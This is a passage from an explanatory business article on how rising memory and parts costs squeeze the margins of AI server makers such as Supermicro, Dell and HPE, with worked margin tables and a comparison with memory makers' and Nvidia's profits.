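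Deloitte expected more pressure on margins as expensive parts moved through the supply chain. It studied five makers (these three, Dell and Cisco), and executives at four of them had warned about this. Among other remedies, Deloitte suggested passing on higher costs and shortening the time between quote and shipment. A repricing clause has much the same effect as shortening that time.

### Why a thin margin can't absorb a 12% cost increase

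Suppose a maker sells a GPU server for $300,000 with a gross margin of 6.3%, the same as Supermicro's at the end of 2025. Before delivery, the cost of parts and assembly rises by 12%.

| | As agreed | Price unchanged | Only the added cost passed on | Margin kept at 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $300,000 | $300,000 | $333,700 | $336,000 |
| Parts and assembly | $281,100 | $314,800 | $314,800 | $314,800 |
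| Gross profit | $18,900 | –$14,800 | $18,900 | $21,200 |

If the price stays the same, the maker loses $14,800 on every server before overheads. It needs an increase of about 5% to cover the cost of the machine. Dell said it faced a loss of this kind on XTX's order.

The last two columns differ by only $2,300, so a maker of GPU servers gains little from protecting its gross margin percentage. On a CPU node with a gross margin of 21%, protecting that percentage adds 27% to the customer's price increase, so buyers of CPU nodes have more reason to ask for proof of the maker's costs.

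If a maker's margin is m, its costs can rise by a fraction m ÷ (1 − m) before its profit is gone. The next table applies this formula to the makers' results.

| Maker | Margin | Cost increase that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, December 2025 quarter | 6.3% (gross) | 7% |
| Supermicro, September 2026 quarter | 12.7% (gross) | 15% |
| HPE Cloud & AI, forecast for fiscal 2027 | about 14% (operating) | 16% |
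| Dell infrastructure, October 2026 quarter | 16.9% (operating) | 20% |

Supermicro has less room to absorb an increase than the table suggests, because its gross margin must also cover overheads. Dell and HPE could survive a 12% increase across the whole business, but their average margins include storage and traditional servers. Profits from other customers would have to cover any loss on a large AI order.

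### The orders still to deliver

Dell's AI backlog of $132.3 billion equals six quarters of AI server sales at the October rate. Dell booked $60.2 billion of AI server orders in the latest quarter, so prices for a large part of the backlog already reflect expensive memory. Older orders are more likely to have prices that no longer cover their costs.

If the cost of filling the whole backlog rose by 5% and Dell couldn't raise any of the prices, it would lose about $6 billion, or most of one quarter's infrastructure profit. This helps explain why Dell wants the right to reprice even while earning record profits. Supply agreements with price ceilings, or parts it has already bought, would reduce the loss.

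Other makers' order figures are harder to compare. Supermicro reported over $60 billion of new orders in August, and Lenovo had an AI server "pipeline" of $21 billion in the spring, which may include sales it was still negotiating. The makers also don't expect relief soon. Neri told analysts in November that memory and flash would stay scarce until the end of 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast*).

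### Where most of the money goes

The memory makers earn far more on each dollar of sales than the server makers do. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* reports that Micron had a gross margin of 85% in its quarter to the end of May 2026, and that SK Hynix had an operating margin of 76% in the second quarter. Micron's prices had risen about 60% in three months, while the amount of memory it sold grew only a few percent. Its gross profit was about $35 billion, three times Dell's in the October quarter, although Dell had higher revenue.

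The memory in Patel and Wong's CPU server became about $20,000 more expensive in a year. Nearly all of that increase is profit for the memory maker, because the chips hardly became more expensive to make. If the server maker keeps an operating margin of 17%, it adds about $4,000 for itself. The customer then pays $24,000 more, five-sixths of which goes to the memory maker.

Much of the money spent on GPU servers goes first to Nvidia. In August, Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall from 74% to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, mainly because of memory. If a chip that sells for $100 costs $26 to make, and both figures rise by $3, the margin drops to just under 72%. Nvidia's forecast is therefore roughly consistent with passing on its extra memory cost without adding profit.
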